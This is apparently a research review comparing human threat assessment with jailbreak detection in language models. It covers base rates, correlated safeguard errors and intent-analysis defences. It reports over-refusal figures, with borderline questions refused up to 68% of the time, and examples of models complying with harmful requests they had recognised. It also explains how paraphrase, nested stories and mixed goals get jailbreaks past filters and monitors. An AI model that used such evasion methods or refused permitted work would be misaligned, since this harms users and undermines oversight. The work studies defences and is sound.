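The figures for school attacks are somewhat different. *Secret Service Releases New Research On School Violence* (2019) announced a study of 41 attacks on American schools between 2008 and 2017. Half the school attackers had shown an unusual or worrying interest in violent topics such as the Columbine shooting, compared with a fifth of the mass attackers. Other people may notice a teenager's reading habits more easily, or the two groups may really differ. Either way, we can't assume that a percentage from one kind of attack holds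 for another.

The U.S. Secret Service's *New Secret Service Report Analyzes Averted Attacks* introduced the agency's study of stopped plots against schools. Such plots are also useful evidence because they include people whose plans failed. But somebody had to discover each plot before researchers could study it, so such a study is bound to over-represent plotters who talked about their plans, and will tend to overstate how common talking is.

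### Testing a structured tool

Researchers have tried to turn the lessons of such cases into tools that different assessors can apply in the same way. One of the best-studied is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which Meloy developed for assessing people who may commit terrorist violence, especially alone. It has eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, and ten longer-term characteristics (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020, *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*). The assessor marks each as present or absent. According to the publisher's page, MHS's *TRAP-18*, assessors should not add up the marks to get a level of risk. They make the final judgement themselves.

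This research does include comparisons. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), a case study with Meloy among its authors, summarises several studies that set attackers beside people who had worried the security services but never attacked. Four warning behaviours distinguished the two groups with medium to large effects:

- researching, planning or preparing an attack
- identifying with past attackers or seeing oneself as a warrior
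- a sudden increase in activity
- signs that the person sees violence as the last resort

This is better evidence for the Secret Service's view than anything in the original study, because harmless people could have shown the same behaviours and mostly didn't. The finding about preparation is the least surprising of the four, since nearly everyone who carries out a planned attack has prepared for it. An investigator needs to know whether he could have seen the preparation in time, without knowing the outcome.

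So far nobody has shown that behaviour tells more than traits or threats. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools, covering 1,106 people and published up to the end of 2021. For TRAP-18, they combined the available results and found a correlation of 0.62 between assessments and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The plausible range ran from 0.35 to 0.77, and results varied a lot between studies. A correlation of 0.62 would be impressive for a prediction of violence, but in every study the outcome was already known when the assessment took place. None of the 20 studies tested whether a tool could predict future violence.

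Knowing the outcome can distort an assessment. Someone who knows that a man bombed a building may read his purchase of fertiliser as preparation, but would think nothing of the same purchase by a gardener. Attackers' files are also much more detailed, because almost all the samples came from public material such as news reports, and journalists will interview the neighbours of a bomber but not those of a man who posted angry messages for a year and then lost interest. An assessor who finds no warning behaviour in a thin file can't tell whether there was none or nobody recorded it.

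Assessors also agree less in practice than in research. Kappa measures how far two assessors agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found good values in research settings, between 0.76 and 0.93. In one of the two field studies, values ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. At the lower end, a person's result depends to a worrying degree on who assesses him.

The review also complicates the contrast between behaviour and traits by citing a meta-analysis of violent extremism in which demographic characteristics explained less than psychological factors and personality did. Threat assessors therefore have good reason not to judge people by age or background, but less reason to dismiss everything about a person's character. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful as checklists of things to consider, but that nobody should base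 an important security decision on them alone.

### A controlled trial in schools

The study with the strongest design in the field had a more modest aim. It was a trial of guidelines that Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed for schools dealing with a pupil who has made a threat. Staff first find out what the pupil meant. If the threat was a joke or a flash of temper, they settle the matter with an explanation or an apology, and they save the full investigation for threats that remain serious.

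Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines in Kindergarten Through Grade 12*, randomly assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to carry on as before, then compared outcomes for 201 pupils who made threats. In schools using the guidelines, a pupil's odds of receiving counselling were about four times as high as in the other schools, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. Parents were also more likely to be called in for a meeting.

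Because assignment was random, the guidelines probably caused these differences. But the researchers measured how schools treated pupils, not whether the guidelines prevented attacks. School attacks are so rare that 40 schools would probably have seen none in a year, with or without the guidelines. The trial also did not compare behaviour with threats as a warning sign, since every pupil in it had made a threat. It showed that schools which look into what a threat means can respond less harshly. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a conversation harms a pupil far less than a long suspension.

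### Why airport behaviour detection is different

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, also tried to find dangerous people by watching how they behaved. Its behaviour detection officers stood near the checkpoints and looked for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who showed enough of these signs got extra screening, and sometimes the police spoke to them too.

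The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little to support this. In *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013), it drew on reviews of more than 400 studies and concluded that people spot deception from such cues no better than chance, or only slightly better. Officers also picked out passengers at widely different rates from one airport to another, which suggests that they were applying the same list differently. The TSA revised its list, but in 2017 the GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators.

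The TSA and the Secret Service would both say they assess behaviour, but they mean different things by it. A TSA officer sees a stranger for a minute or two and has to infer a state of mind from his face and movements. A passenger may sweat because he is carrying a bomb, or because he hates flying, is late, or has just quarrelled with his wife. The officer doesn't know how the passenger usually looks, and has almost no way to find out which explanation is true.

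An investigator has time to corroborate a suspicion or find that it was mistaken. The GAO's findings are evidence against judging people by their demeanour, but they don't show whether slower investigation works. The studies of attackers and of TRAP-18 suggest that the evidence that it does is limited.

Demeanour can still be useful evidence in some settings. Among the mass attackers who had worried other people, the most common cause of concern was demeanour and mental well-being, at 58%, ahead of threats and disturbing messages at 49% and physical violence at 46%. The people who noticed included relatives, colleagues and neighbours, many of whom had known the attacker for years and could see that he had changed. An officer at a checkpoint can learn less from a stranger's scowl, and a model that receives a single prompt from a stranger is closer to the officer's position.

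## What must be true for this reasoning to work on prompts?

A colleague who notices that a man has changed and an airport officer who notices that a stranger is sweating both infer intent from behaviour. The colleague usually has better evidence. Probability theory explains why, and it also helps identify what a jailbreak detector would need before it could infer much about a user's goal from his behaviour.

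### How behaviour reveals a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave a mathematical account of how people work out what someone else is trying to do. They assume that people choose fairly efficient ways of getting what they want. An observer can then reason backwards and ask which goal would have made the person's actions a sensible choice. This is Bayesian goal inference, after Bayes' rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

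P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability that someone has a particular goal, given his actions and circumstances. It is proportional to (∝) the probability that he would act this way if he had that goal, multiplied by the prior probability, or prior, which is the probability that he had the goal before he did anything.

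In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes, each with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the dot had to go round a wall, and the shortest routes to A and B were almost the same until it had passed the wall. Up to that point, participants thought A and B were about equally likely, however far the dot had travelled. One step towards A or B then resolved most of their uncertainty.

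Other mazes had a gap in the wall, which gave the dot a shortcut to B. When the dot went round the wall anyway, participants gave B a much lower probability, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

A tester and a thief would both send the email tester's opening message, and further details about the company don't help tell them apart if a thief would add them too. Their routes divide at the request for a version aimed at a bank's customers. An offer from the model to plan the whole exercise, including the report to managers, could work like the gap, since many testers would accept it. A user who ignores the offer and asks again for the message alone looks only slightly more like a thief, because a tester may already have a plan.

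A conversation is harder to interpret than a maze. The participants knew all the possible goals and could see every wall, but an analyst has to guess why someone wants a fraudulent email. That person may be a tester, a thief, a novelist, a teacher or merely curious. If the analyst forgets that consultants often test several companies, the request about the bank will look more damning than it is. Unlike the dot, a thief also has a reason to mislead people.

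People also change their minds. The model version that best matched participants' ratings let the dot switch goals partway through. If goals rarely change, an observer should give old and recent actions nearly equal weight, but if goals change often, only recent actions matter much. The tester who asks about the bank may have been lying from the start, or he may have just taken on a new client.

### How much one request should count

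The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one goal than under another. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. For the email tester, it is the probability that a thief would make a request divided by the probability that an honest tester would. Multiplying the odds that he is a thief by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

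Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people send the tester's opening message, of whom 1,000 are thieves and the rest are honest testers. A fifth of the thieves go on to ask for the bank version, but only one in 1,000 testers does. A thief is then 200 times as likely as a tester to ask for it, but because 200 thieves and 999 testers ask, only about 17% of the people asking are thieves. If 50,000 of the million were thieves, about 91% of the people asking would be thieves.

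Wording usually has a much lower ratio than this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, points out that harmless requests about defensive cybersecurity or fraud prevention can share their vocabulary with harmful ones.

JailbreakBench, a collection of test prompts, contains a request similar to the email tester's. It asks for an email that prompts a user for their login details, and is labelled harmless. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tries to detect jailbreaks from patterns in a model's internal processing. Its method separated harmful from harmless prompts less well when the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench rather than from ordinary chats. The paper describes the login request as closely aligned with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The detector's result conflicts with the label, and the text of the request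 isn't enough to determine which is right.

Threat assessors start from presumptions that have a similar effect to ratios, though they don't calculate any. Fein and Vossekuil tell investigators to presume that someone with an odd interest in a politician is harmless, which in effect gives him a low prior probability of being dangerous. They tell investigators to presume the opposite about someone who has also sought a weapon, which makes sense if harmless admirers seldom do that.

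### Searching ten million users

The prior matters even more when a detector screens everybody. In another invented example, an AI company has 10 million users, 100 of whom are dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of the dangerous users with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flags 90 dangerous users and 99,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users is dangerous.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes a similar calculation for lie-detector tests of staff at US government laboratories. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is more accurate than the evidence supported. A setting that catches eight of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A higher threshold for flagging people reduces that number to 39 but misses eight of the spies.

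The Council advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation but never justify action against an employee by itself. Doctors can often use an imperfect screening test well because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph.

It also matters whether the tester is investigating a particular incident or screening a whole population. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy concerned specific incidents, where an examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home. The Council expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vaguer and even an honest employee may not know what counts as a truthful answer. Threat assessors usually begin with a report about a particular person, so they have something definite to check, and that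 person is probably more likely to pose a threat than a random member of the public. A system that reads every prompt is screening, so evidence that investigators can sort through reported cases would not show that the same reasoning works on millions of people whom nobody has reported.

A general accuracy score can hide this problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether language models can find malicious employees in the records of a simulated company. Two models tied at 0.80 on F1, which balances finding the culprits against making false accusations. Yet one sent three people for investigation and had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on ordinary behaviour, while the other sent 41 and had a rate of 81.3%. A company that compared them by F1 alone might choose the second model and investigate most of its staff.

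### Why two tests may be little better than one

The obvious remedy is to test people again. Suppose the company with 10 million users runs a second, equally good test on everyone the first one flagged, and acts only on people both tests flag. If the tests are independent, 81 dangerous people and about 1,000 innocent ones remain, so roughly 7.5% of them are dangerous. A third independent test would leave about 73 dangerous people and 10 innocent ones.

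Independence requires that, among innocent people, a false alarm on one test does not make a false alarm on the other more likely, and that the same holds for correct detections among dangerous people. Two tests applied to the same text will rarely meet this requirement. For example, if a novelist's question about stolen passwords sets off one test, it may well set off the other for the same reason.

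A formula shows how much this matters. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it to find the chance that an attack gets past two safeguards, but it works equally well for false alarms:

P(both tests flag an innocent user) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false-alarm rates, and ρ is the correlation between the tests' verdicts on innocent users. When ρ is 0, the tests are independent and only the first term remains. If both rates are 1%, the first term is 0.01% and the second is ρ times 0.99%, so the second is larger once ρ exceeds about 0.01. The table applies the formula to the 10 million users, assuming the same correlation among dangerous users as among innocent ones.

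| Correlation between the tests | Dangerous users flagged twice | Innocent users flagged twice | Share of those flagged who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 10,900 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 50,500 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the two tests together flag about 11 times as many innocent people as they would if they were uncorrelated, even though a correlation that small would look negligible in many studies. The medical statistics paper *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* used the midpoint of the possible overlap to represent moderate dependence. For these two tests, the midpoint is a correlation of 0.5, which removes nearly all the benefit of testing twice.

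Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only if they rest on different biology, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other for the microbe's genetic material.

The rule for combining tests also matters. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts requiring both results to be positive with accepting either one. Layered AI safeguards often follow the "either" rule, refusing if any layer flags the prompt. With two independent tests, that rule would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous users but flag about 199,000 innocent ones.

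### Do AI safeguards make independent errors?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They made ten judges by prompting five models in two ways each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These models were comparing answers, not inferring anyone's intentions, but the result suggests that a model from another company may not provide an independent second opinion.

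Repeating a question to the same model may help even less. The intent checker in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* takes a vote among several verdicts on the same conversation. If neither side leads by at least two votes, the system submits the request again, along with the competing arguments. Repeated voting can reduce random variation in the model's answers, but it can't distinguish a tester from a thief if the conversation fits both equally well.

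Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A probe might detect a harmful request even when a disguise has led the model to answer it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading activations across 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded or reframed.

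Readings taken at the end of the user's request were largely independent of whether the model would refuse, but they were weak. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked requests by harmfulness better than Latent Guard, an earlier monitor of this kind. Readings taken just before the reply worked better, catching 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But these readings largely tracked whether the model would refuse, so they would be of little use against a disguise that left the model with no tendency to refuse.

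Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this pairing for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. Anthropic then ran a system of this kind in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. The probe can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone by itself, much as a preliminary police inquiry need not lead to a full investigation.

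This system shows that two readings of the same exchange can complement each other. But both checked for dangerous content, without any information about the user from outside the exchange. A better reading of the email tester's messages won't reveal whether he works for the company he claims to be testing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards around one model did not fail independently. Some harmful requests were easier than others to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, which explained much of the overlap in failures. They designed attacks separately for each safeguard, so the result shows which kinds of harm tend to get through but not whether the same prompt would defeat two safeguards at once.

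### What corroboration adds

Corroboration is valuable because evidence from different sources tends to be wrong for different reasons. In one of Fein and Vossekuil's examples, a man calls the police about a tenant in his building. While fixing her toilet, he saw posters of a film actor covering her walls. Another tenant has told him that the woman said she and the actor would both be dead in a week. He has now read that the actor will attend a dinner in the city early the following week.

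Many harmless fans have posters, and a neighbour might have invented or misheard the remark. But a neighbour's malice would not explain the posters, and neither the posters nor the remark could have influenced the actor's schedule. Together, the posters, the remark and the schedule are much stronger evidence than three alarming messages from one person. The police still heard all of this from one caller, so an investigator would need to speak to the other tenant and confirm the date of the dinner.

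### Comparing the investigator's position with the model's

An investigator can combine such reports because they concern one identifiable person. Fein and Vossekuil recommend recording a subject's aliases, date of birth, addresses, photograph and handwriting samples. An AI company may know little more about a user than an email address. One person can open several accounts, so a system may fail to connect two requests from the same person. Several people can also share an account, so it may attribute one user's requests to another.

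A lasting identity also gives a person a history, so a new investigator can look up what an earlier one found. An AI company can use an account's history much the same way if it keeps the records and lets the detector see them. Months of questions about staff training would make the email tester's story more plausible, although a thief could have taken over the account. A new account has no history, and most new users are presumably innocent.

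The largest difference may be that an investigator can talk to people around the subject, while a model usually hears only from the user. In an investigation, even evidence supplied by the subject is sometimes hard to fake. In September 1988 an anonymous letter-writer told a presidential candidate that he had carried a gun at a rally and stood within shooting range of the candidate, and he enclosed three photographs. Analysis suggested that whoever took them had been within 100 feet of the candidate, which supported the claim about the distance but not the claim about the gun.

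A chat user can paste in a letter of authorisation, but a thief could write one in a minute. The AI company would get better evidence by sending a confirmation request to the security department of the company the user says he is testing, at an address he didn't supply. The department could then act as a witness, though honest testers would lose some time and privacy. This check would not expose a corrupt member of the department.

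A model can respond with questions more easily than an investigator can, such as who approved the test or what will happen to the passwords. But the answers help only if a thief would answer differently or if somebody can check them. Fein and Vossekuil suggest asking subjects about their recent activities partly because investigators can look for evidence of what they say. Without such checks, the model only gets more of the user's story, which may later turn out to be inconsistent but may also be well prepared.

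The investigator also has time to wait for records and see what the subject does next, while a chatbot's users expect an answer in seconds. The model can gain some time by giving limited help first and seeing what the user asks for afterwards. A company can also send a few cases to human reviewers, but it could not send them 550,000 of every 10 million exchanges.

### Where the harmful step happens

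Someone planning a physical attack has to prepare for it, and each step takes time and may leave a witness or a receipt. In a jailbreak, the step the user needs is the model's answer, and he may get it before he has done anything that resembles preparation. A thief, for example, may get a phishing email in reply to his first message. He still has to send it and use the stolen passwords, but by then the AI company probably can't see what he is doing.

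However, the model controls this step. The police can't easily take a rifle from someone who bought it legally, but a model can decline to write an email without deciding that the user is a criminal. The Anthropic system can wait until the model has begun to answer, because it checks the text as the model produces it.

A model therefore needs less certainty to withhold an answer than the police need to arrest someone. If p is the probability that the user is a thief, H the harm of helping a thief and C the cost of refusing an honest tester, refusing does less expected harm than helping when:

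p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that helping a thief does 20 times as much harm as refusing a tester. The model should then refuse when the probability that the sender is a thief exceeds about 5%. In the invented example with 1,000 thieves among a million senders, it would help with the opening message, where that probability was 0.1%, and refuse the request about the bank, where it was 17%. Closing the user's account or reporting him to the police would harm an innocent person far more than a refusal. If that harm were as great as the harm of letting a thief continue, the threshold for taking those steps would be 50%, and the 17% for the bank request would be well below it.

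## Can the goal be separated from the framing within a single prompt?

Before a detector can decide whether to refuse a request, it has to identify the request's goal. With a user's first message, it has only the text, which mixes the goal with the framing. Newer defences, unlike simple filters, try to separate the two, either by having a language model describe the goal or by looking for it in the model's internal workings.

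### Why a new framing gets past a filter

The simplest filters block prompts that contain certain words or patterns. Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, note that these filters need little computing power but that paraphrasing easily defeats them. A filter that blocks the word "password" misses a request for "login details" and also blocks a prompt from someone who has forgotten their own password.

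Other filters detect unusual text by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts each next word in a passage. Strings of characters that nobody would ordinarily type have high perplexity. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and used a GPT model to score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack that adds odd strings to a request averaged 4.80 without the filter and 1.00 with it. AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable prompts, averaged 4.86 with or without the filter.

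A developer can also compare each prompt with a collection of known attacks, but the collection goes out of date quickly. Farzam and colleagues used a language model to write up to ten new framings for each goal in their test material, and an attacker can generate new framings just as easily.

Another common defence rewrites every prompt before the model answers it. This breaks up odd strings, but a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a request, even when the request is harmful. In the same tests on Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the score for the odd-string attack from 4.80 to 1.86, but the score for an attack that hides its goal in nested stories rose slightly, from 3.68 to 3.88.

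### Asking the model to state the intention

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the model what a request is for. The model first states the essential intention behind the request, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, without answering it. It then answers with that intention in mind, under instructions to follow its safety rules strictly. If a user asks for a film scene that explains how to cheat in an online exam, the model should write that the user wants a guide to cheating, then decline to provide one.

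Zhang and colleagues tried this on eight models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama and Vicuna. They used some jailbreaks written by people and others generated by software. Their main measure, the attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful help), fell by an average of 48.2 percentage points. For Vicuna-7B it fell from 79.0% to 2.9%, and for the larger MPT-30B from 70.0% to 8.3%. GPT-3.5 already resisted most of the attacks, and its rate fell from 4.0% to 0.2%.

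Some of these rates may be too low. On most of the test sets, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can open with a refusal and then give the harmful details. For one large set of handwritten jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge instead, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators about 96% of the time.

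It is less clear that the stated intention accounts for most of the defence's effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's statement with a blank placeholder or random text before asking for the answer. Even when they replaced every statement, the attack success rate on the handwritten set stayed below 10%, far lower than with no defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, in which a round of safety analysis comes before the answer. Correct intentions reduced the rate further. A simple reminder to be safe was much weaker than the full exchange, leaving Vicuna-7B with an average attack success rate of 48.0%.

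Zhang and colleagues also report that several models recognised the intention behind nearly 100% of the jailbreaks. However, they counted any reply that began with the prescribed opening phrase as recognising the intention, so the percentage measures how often a model followed the format. They observed that such replies went on to analyse the intention correctly.

A model can also state the harmful intention behind a request and then help with it. On one test set, MPT-30B almost always stated the intention, yet 19.3% of its final answers were harmful. Vicuna-7B stated the intention just as reliably, but 0.3% of its final answers were harmful.

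It is uncertain how much Intention Analysis worsens the answers honest users get. When GPT-4 judged each model's answers to ordinary questions against those of an older model, Intention Analysis lowered Llama3-8B's win rate from 78.8% to 69.6% but barely changed Llama2-7B's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on Llama2-7B, whose score for answer quality on harmless prompts fell from 4.06 to 2.41 out of 5. They used different questions and a different judge, and they were comparing Intention Analysis with their own defence.

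### When the disguise takes over the analysis

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Intention Analysis on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Three kinds of elaborate attack still succeeded between 9% and 13% of the time. The model has to read a disguise to analyse it, and may follow instructions in the disguise instead of the defender's.

In one of their examples, the model correctly stated that the user wanted an article discouraging vaccination, then wrote the article in the same reply. It refused at the next stage, after it had already produced the harmful text. Unlike an investigator interviewing a suspect, a model analysing a jailbreak is also its target, and may carry out the user's plan in the process.

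A developer could train the model to infer intent, so the defence depends less on an instruction in the prompt. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* takes this approach and reports that it worked against a wide range of attacks but gave only limited protection against attackers with access to the model's internals.

### Asking again without the story

Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed Safety-Aware Intent Defense (SAID) to keep the analysis of a prompt separate from the answer. The model first summarises the prompt's goal in one sentence, ignoring background stories and indirect phrasing. The instruction for this step doesn't hint that the prompt may be harmful, which should reduce needless refusals. If a prompt is longer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the system splits it and extracts a goal from each part, because the goal may be scattered through a long story.

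SAID then in effect checks whether the model would help someone who asked for each extracted goal plainly. It sends each goal to the model as a new request, with a short opening phrase in front, and reads up to 100 tokens of the reply. If the model refuses any of the goals, SAID rejects the original prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt as usual.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 50 opening phrases and kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while replies to harmless prompts stayed above a set standard. On one model, Guanaco, the short and neutral "Can I" worked well. Wordier openings led the model to refuse fewer harmful requests.

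The reported figures are the average harmfulness of replies across six attacks, on the same scale from 1 to 5, not attack success rates. SAID reduced the average from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna-7B, from 4.16 to 1.27 on Guanaco and from 3.05 to 1.03 on Vicuna-13B. Llama2-7B was already fairly safe at 1.55, and its score fell to 1.03. Intention Analysis did about as well on three of the four models but much worse on Guanaco, at 2.26. SAID also did less damage to ordinary answers, whose quality score fell from 3.84 to 3.76 on Vicuna-7B and from 3.66 to 3.39 on Guanaco, the largest drop.

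But Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the defence's side effects on ordinary harmless prompts. For instance, they chose the opening phrase using everyday tasks and checked that none contained a harmful request. A defence that does well on such prompts, answering every question about recipes, can still refuse a novelist's harmless request.

SAID would probably reduce the email tester's message to something like "write an email that gets staff to reveal their passwords", which a cautious model would refuse. SAID discards his job as part of the framing, even though nothing else in the message could make the request acceptable. This is sensible if most such stories are false, but it treats an honest explanation the same way as a disguise.

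Rejecting a prompt when any one of its goals draws a refusal also makes harmless prompts more likely to be rejected. If each harmless goal has a 2% chance of drawing a refusal, independently of the others, a prompt with four harmless goals has a 1 − 0.98⁴ chance of rejection, or about 8%.

### Finding the goal in the answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues observe that an answer tends to reveal the purpose of the request. If someone asks for a poem in order to get dangerous instructions, the poem is useless unless it contains the instructions. Their defence, SENTINEL, therefore lets the model begin its answer, then looks for the parts of the prompt that the answer matches.

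It divides the prompt and the answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and represents the meaning of each window by a list of numbers taken from the model's final layer. It then chooses a weight for every window so as to minimise:

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

Here p holds the weights for the prompt's windows and q those for the answer's, and each set adds up to 1. D₁₂ contains the distances in meaning between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term is small when the heavily weighted windows resemble each other. D₁₁ and D₂₂ contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting these terms favours a varied selection, which stops the method from selecting a single matching pair of phrases and losing the context. The constant α, which Chen, Wang and colleagues set to 0.25, controls how much variety counts.

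SENTINEL drops the low-weight text and feeds the remaining fragments back into the model. If the model's internal state is then similar enough to its state when it reads harmful requests, SENTINEL halts the answer and adds a refusal. It repeats this check every ten tokens, up to ten times.

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, with 300 test cases for each. They also asked 2,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 borderline ones, which are safe to answer but resemble harmful ones. The table shows each model's results without SENTINEL and then with it. The attack success rates are averages over the seven attacks.

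| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary questions refused | Borderline questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 22.4% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 18.4% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5% → 2.9% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

The last column matters most to people like the email tester. Over-refusal looks negligible on ordinary questions, but SENTINEL made the models refuse between a fifth and a third of the borderline ones. Most rival defences caused even more refusals on these questions. With Circuit Breaker, Mistral-7B refused 67.9% of them. Even so, if a quarter of the 999,000 honest testers in the earlier invented example were refused, about 250,000 people would be turned away to stop at most 1,000 thieves.

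All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. A leading 2026 model would probably be better at telling borderline questions from harmful ones, so it could over-refuse much less.

The evidence that extracting the goal matters is stronger for SENTINEL than for Intention Analysis. Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced SENTINEL's weights with random ones, much as Zhang and colleagues had replaced the stated intentions. With random weights, the system often mistook jailbreaks for harmless prompts. When the weights picked out the words of the original request, the model became much more likely to refuse.

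In a separate test on two models, SENTINEL was least effective against an attack that mixes harmful and harmless goals in one prompt. That attack succeeded 6.3% of the time on Llama3.1-8B and 8.7% on Qwen2.5-14B, while two attacks that rely on long disguises succeeded less than 1% of the time. On the four models in the table, the mixing attack succeeded at most 3% of the time.

### Two stages with one source of evidence

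Intention Analysis and the evaluation that Fein and Vossekuil teach to investigators both have two stages. But an investigator has interviews, records and the accounts of people who know the subject at both stages.

Intention Analysis receives no comparable information from anyone else. The model summarises the prompt and then reads its own summary. SAID questions the model about shorter versions of the same prompt. SENTINEL also uses the model's answer, which can make the request clearer, but the model produced that answer from the prompt.

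A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, shows why this limits them:

I(U; Z) ≤ I(U; X)

U is what the user means to do, X is the prompt, and Z is any summary, score or verdict that a system computes from the prompt. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No analysis of the prompt can produce more information about the user's plans than the prompt contains, but a good one can make that information easier to use.

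In the film scene about exams, the goal is visible because the prompt itself asks for the guide to cheating. The prompt alone can't distinguish the email tester from the thief, because both send the same message. The defences can separate the task from the story around it, but only later messages might show what the user will do with the result.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Other defences skip the written analysis and, like the probes described earlier, read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers treat the activations at one layer as a point in a high-dimensional space. They average the points for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts separately, then take the direction from one average to the other and measure how far along it a new prompt lies. SENTINEL scores its fragments this way.

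*HARC* (2026) finds that a model has separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Plainly harmful prompts score highly on both, and harmless prompts on neither. With jailbreaks the two scores diverge, so a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. This may be what happened when MPT-30B stated a harmful intention and then gave harmful help.

Developers can also push a model's activations along the refusal direction to make it refuse, a technique called steering. *AlphaSteer* (2025) explains that steering every prompt can make the model refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about who created the Superman cartoon character. The system therefore has to identify which prompts to steer, and a disguise makes that harder by moving a harmful prompt closer to the harmless ones.

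In *InDe-LLM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to undo that movement. Their system projects each prompt into a subspace, a restricted set of directions, which they choose so that harmless prompts are unaffected. A harmful intention should then stand out from its context, and the system steers the model to refuse.

InDe-LLM outperformed rival defences by 27.2% to 43.5% across three models and ten attacks. Wang and colleagues also report that it remained useful on harmless prompts and worked against previously unseen attacks. These margins are hard to compare with SENTINEL's results because they don't show how many attacks still succeeded. Harmless prompts are also a weaker test of usefulness than the borderline questions that SENTINEL handled poorly.

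### Training on pairs of prompts

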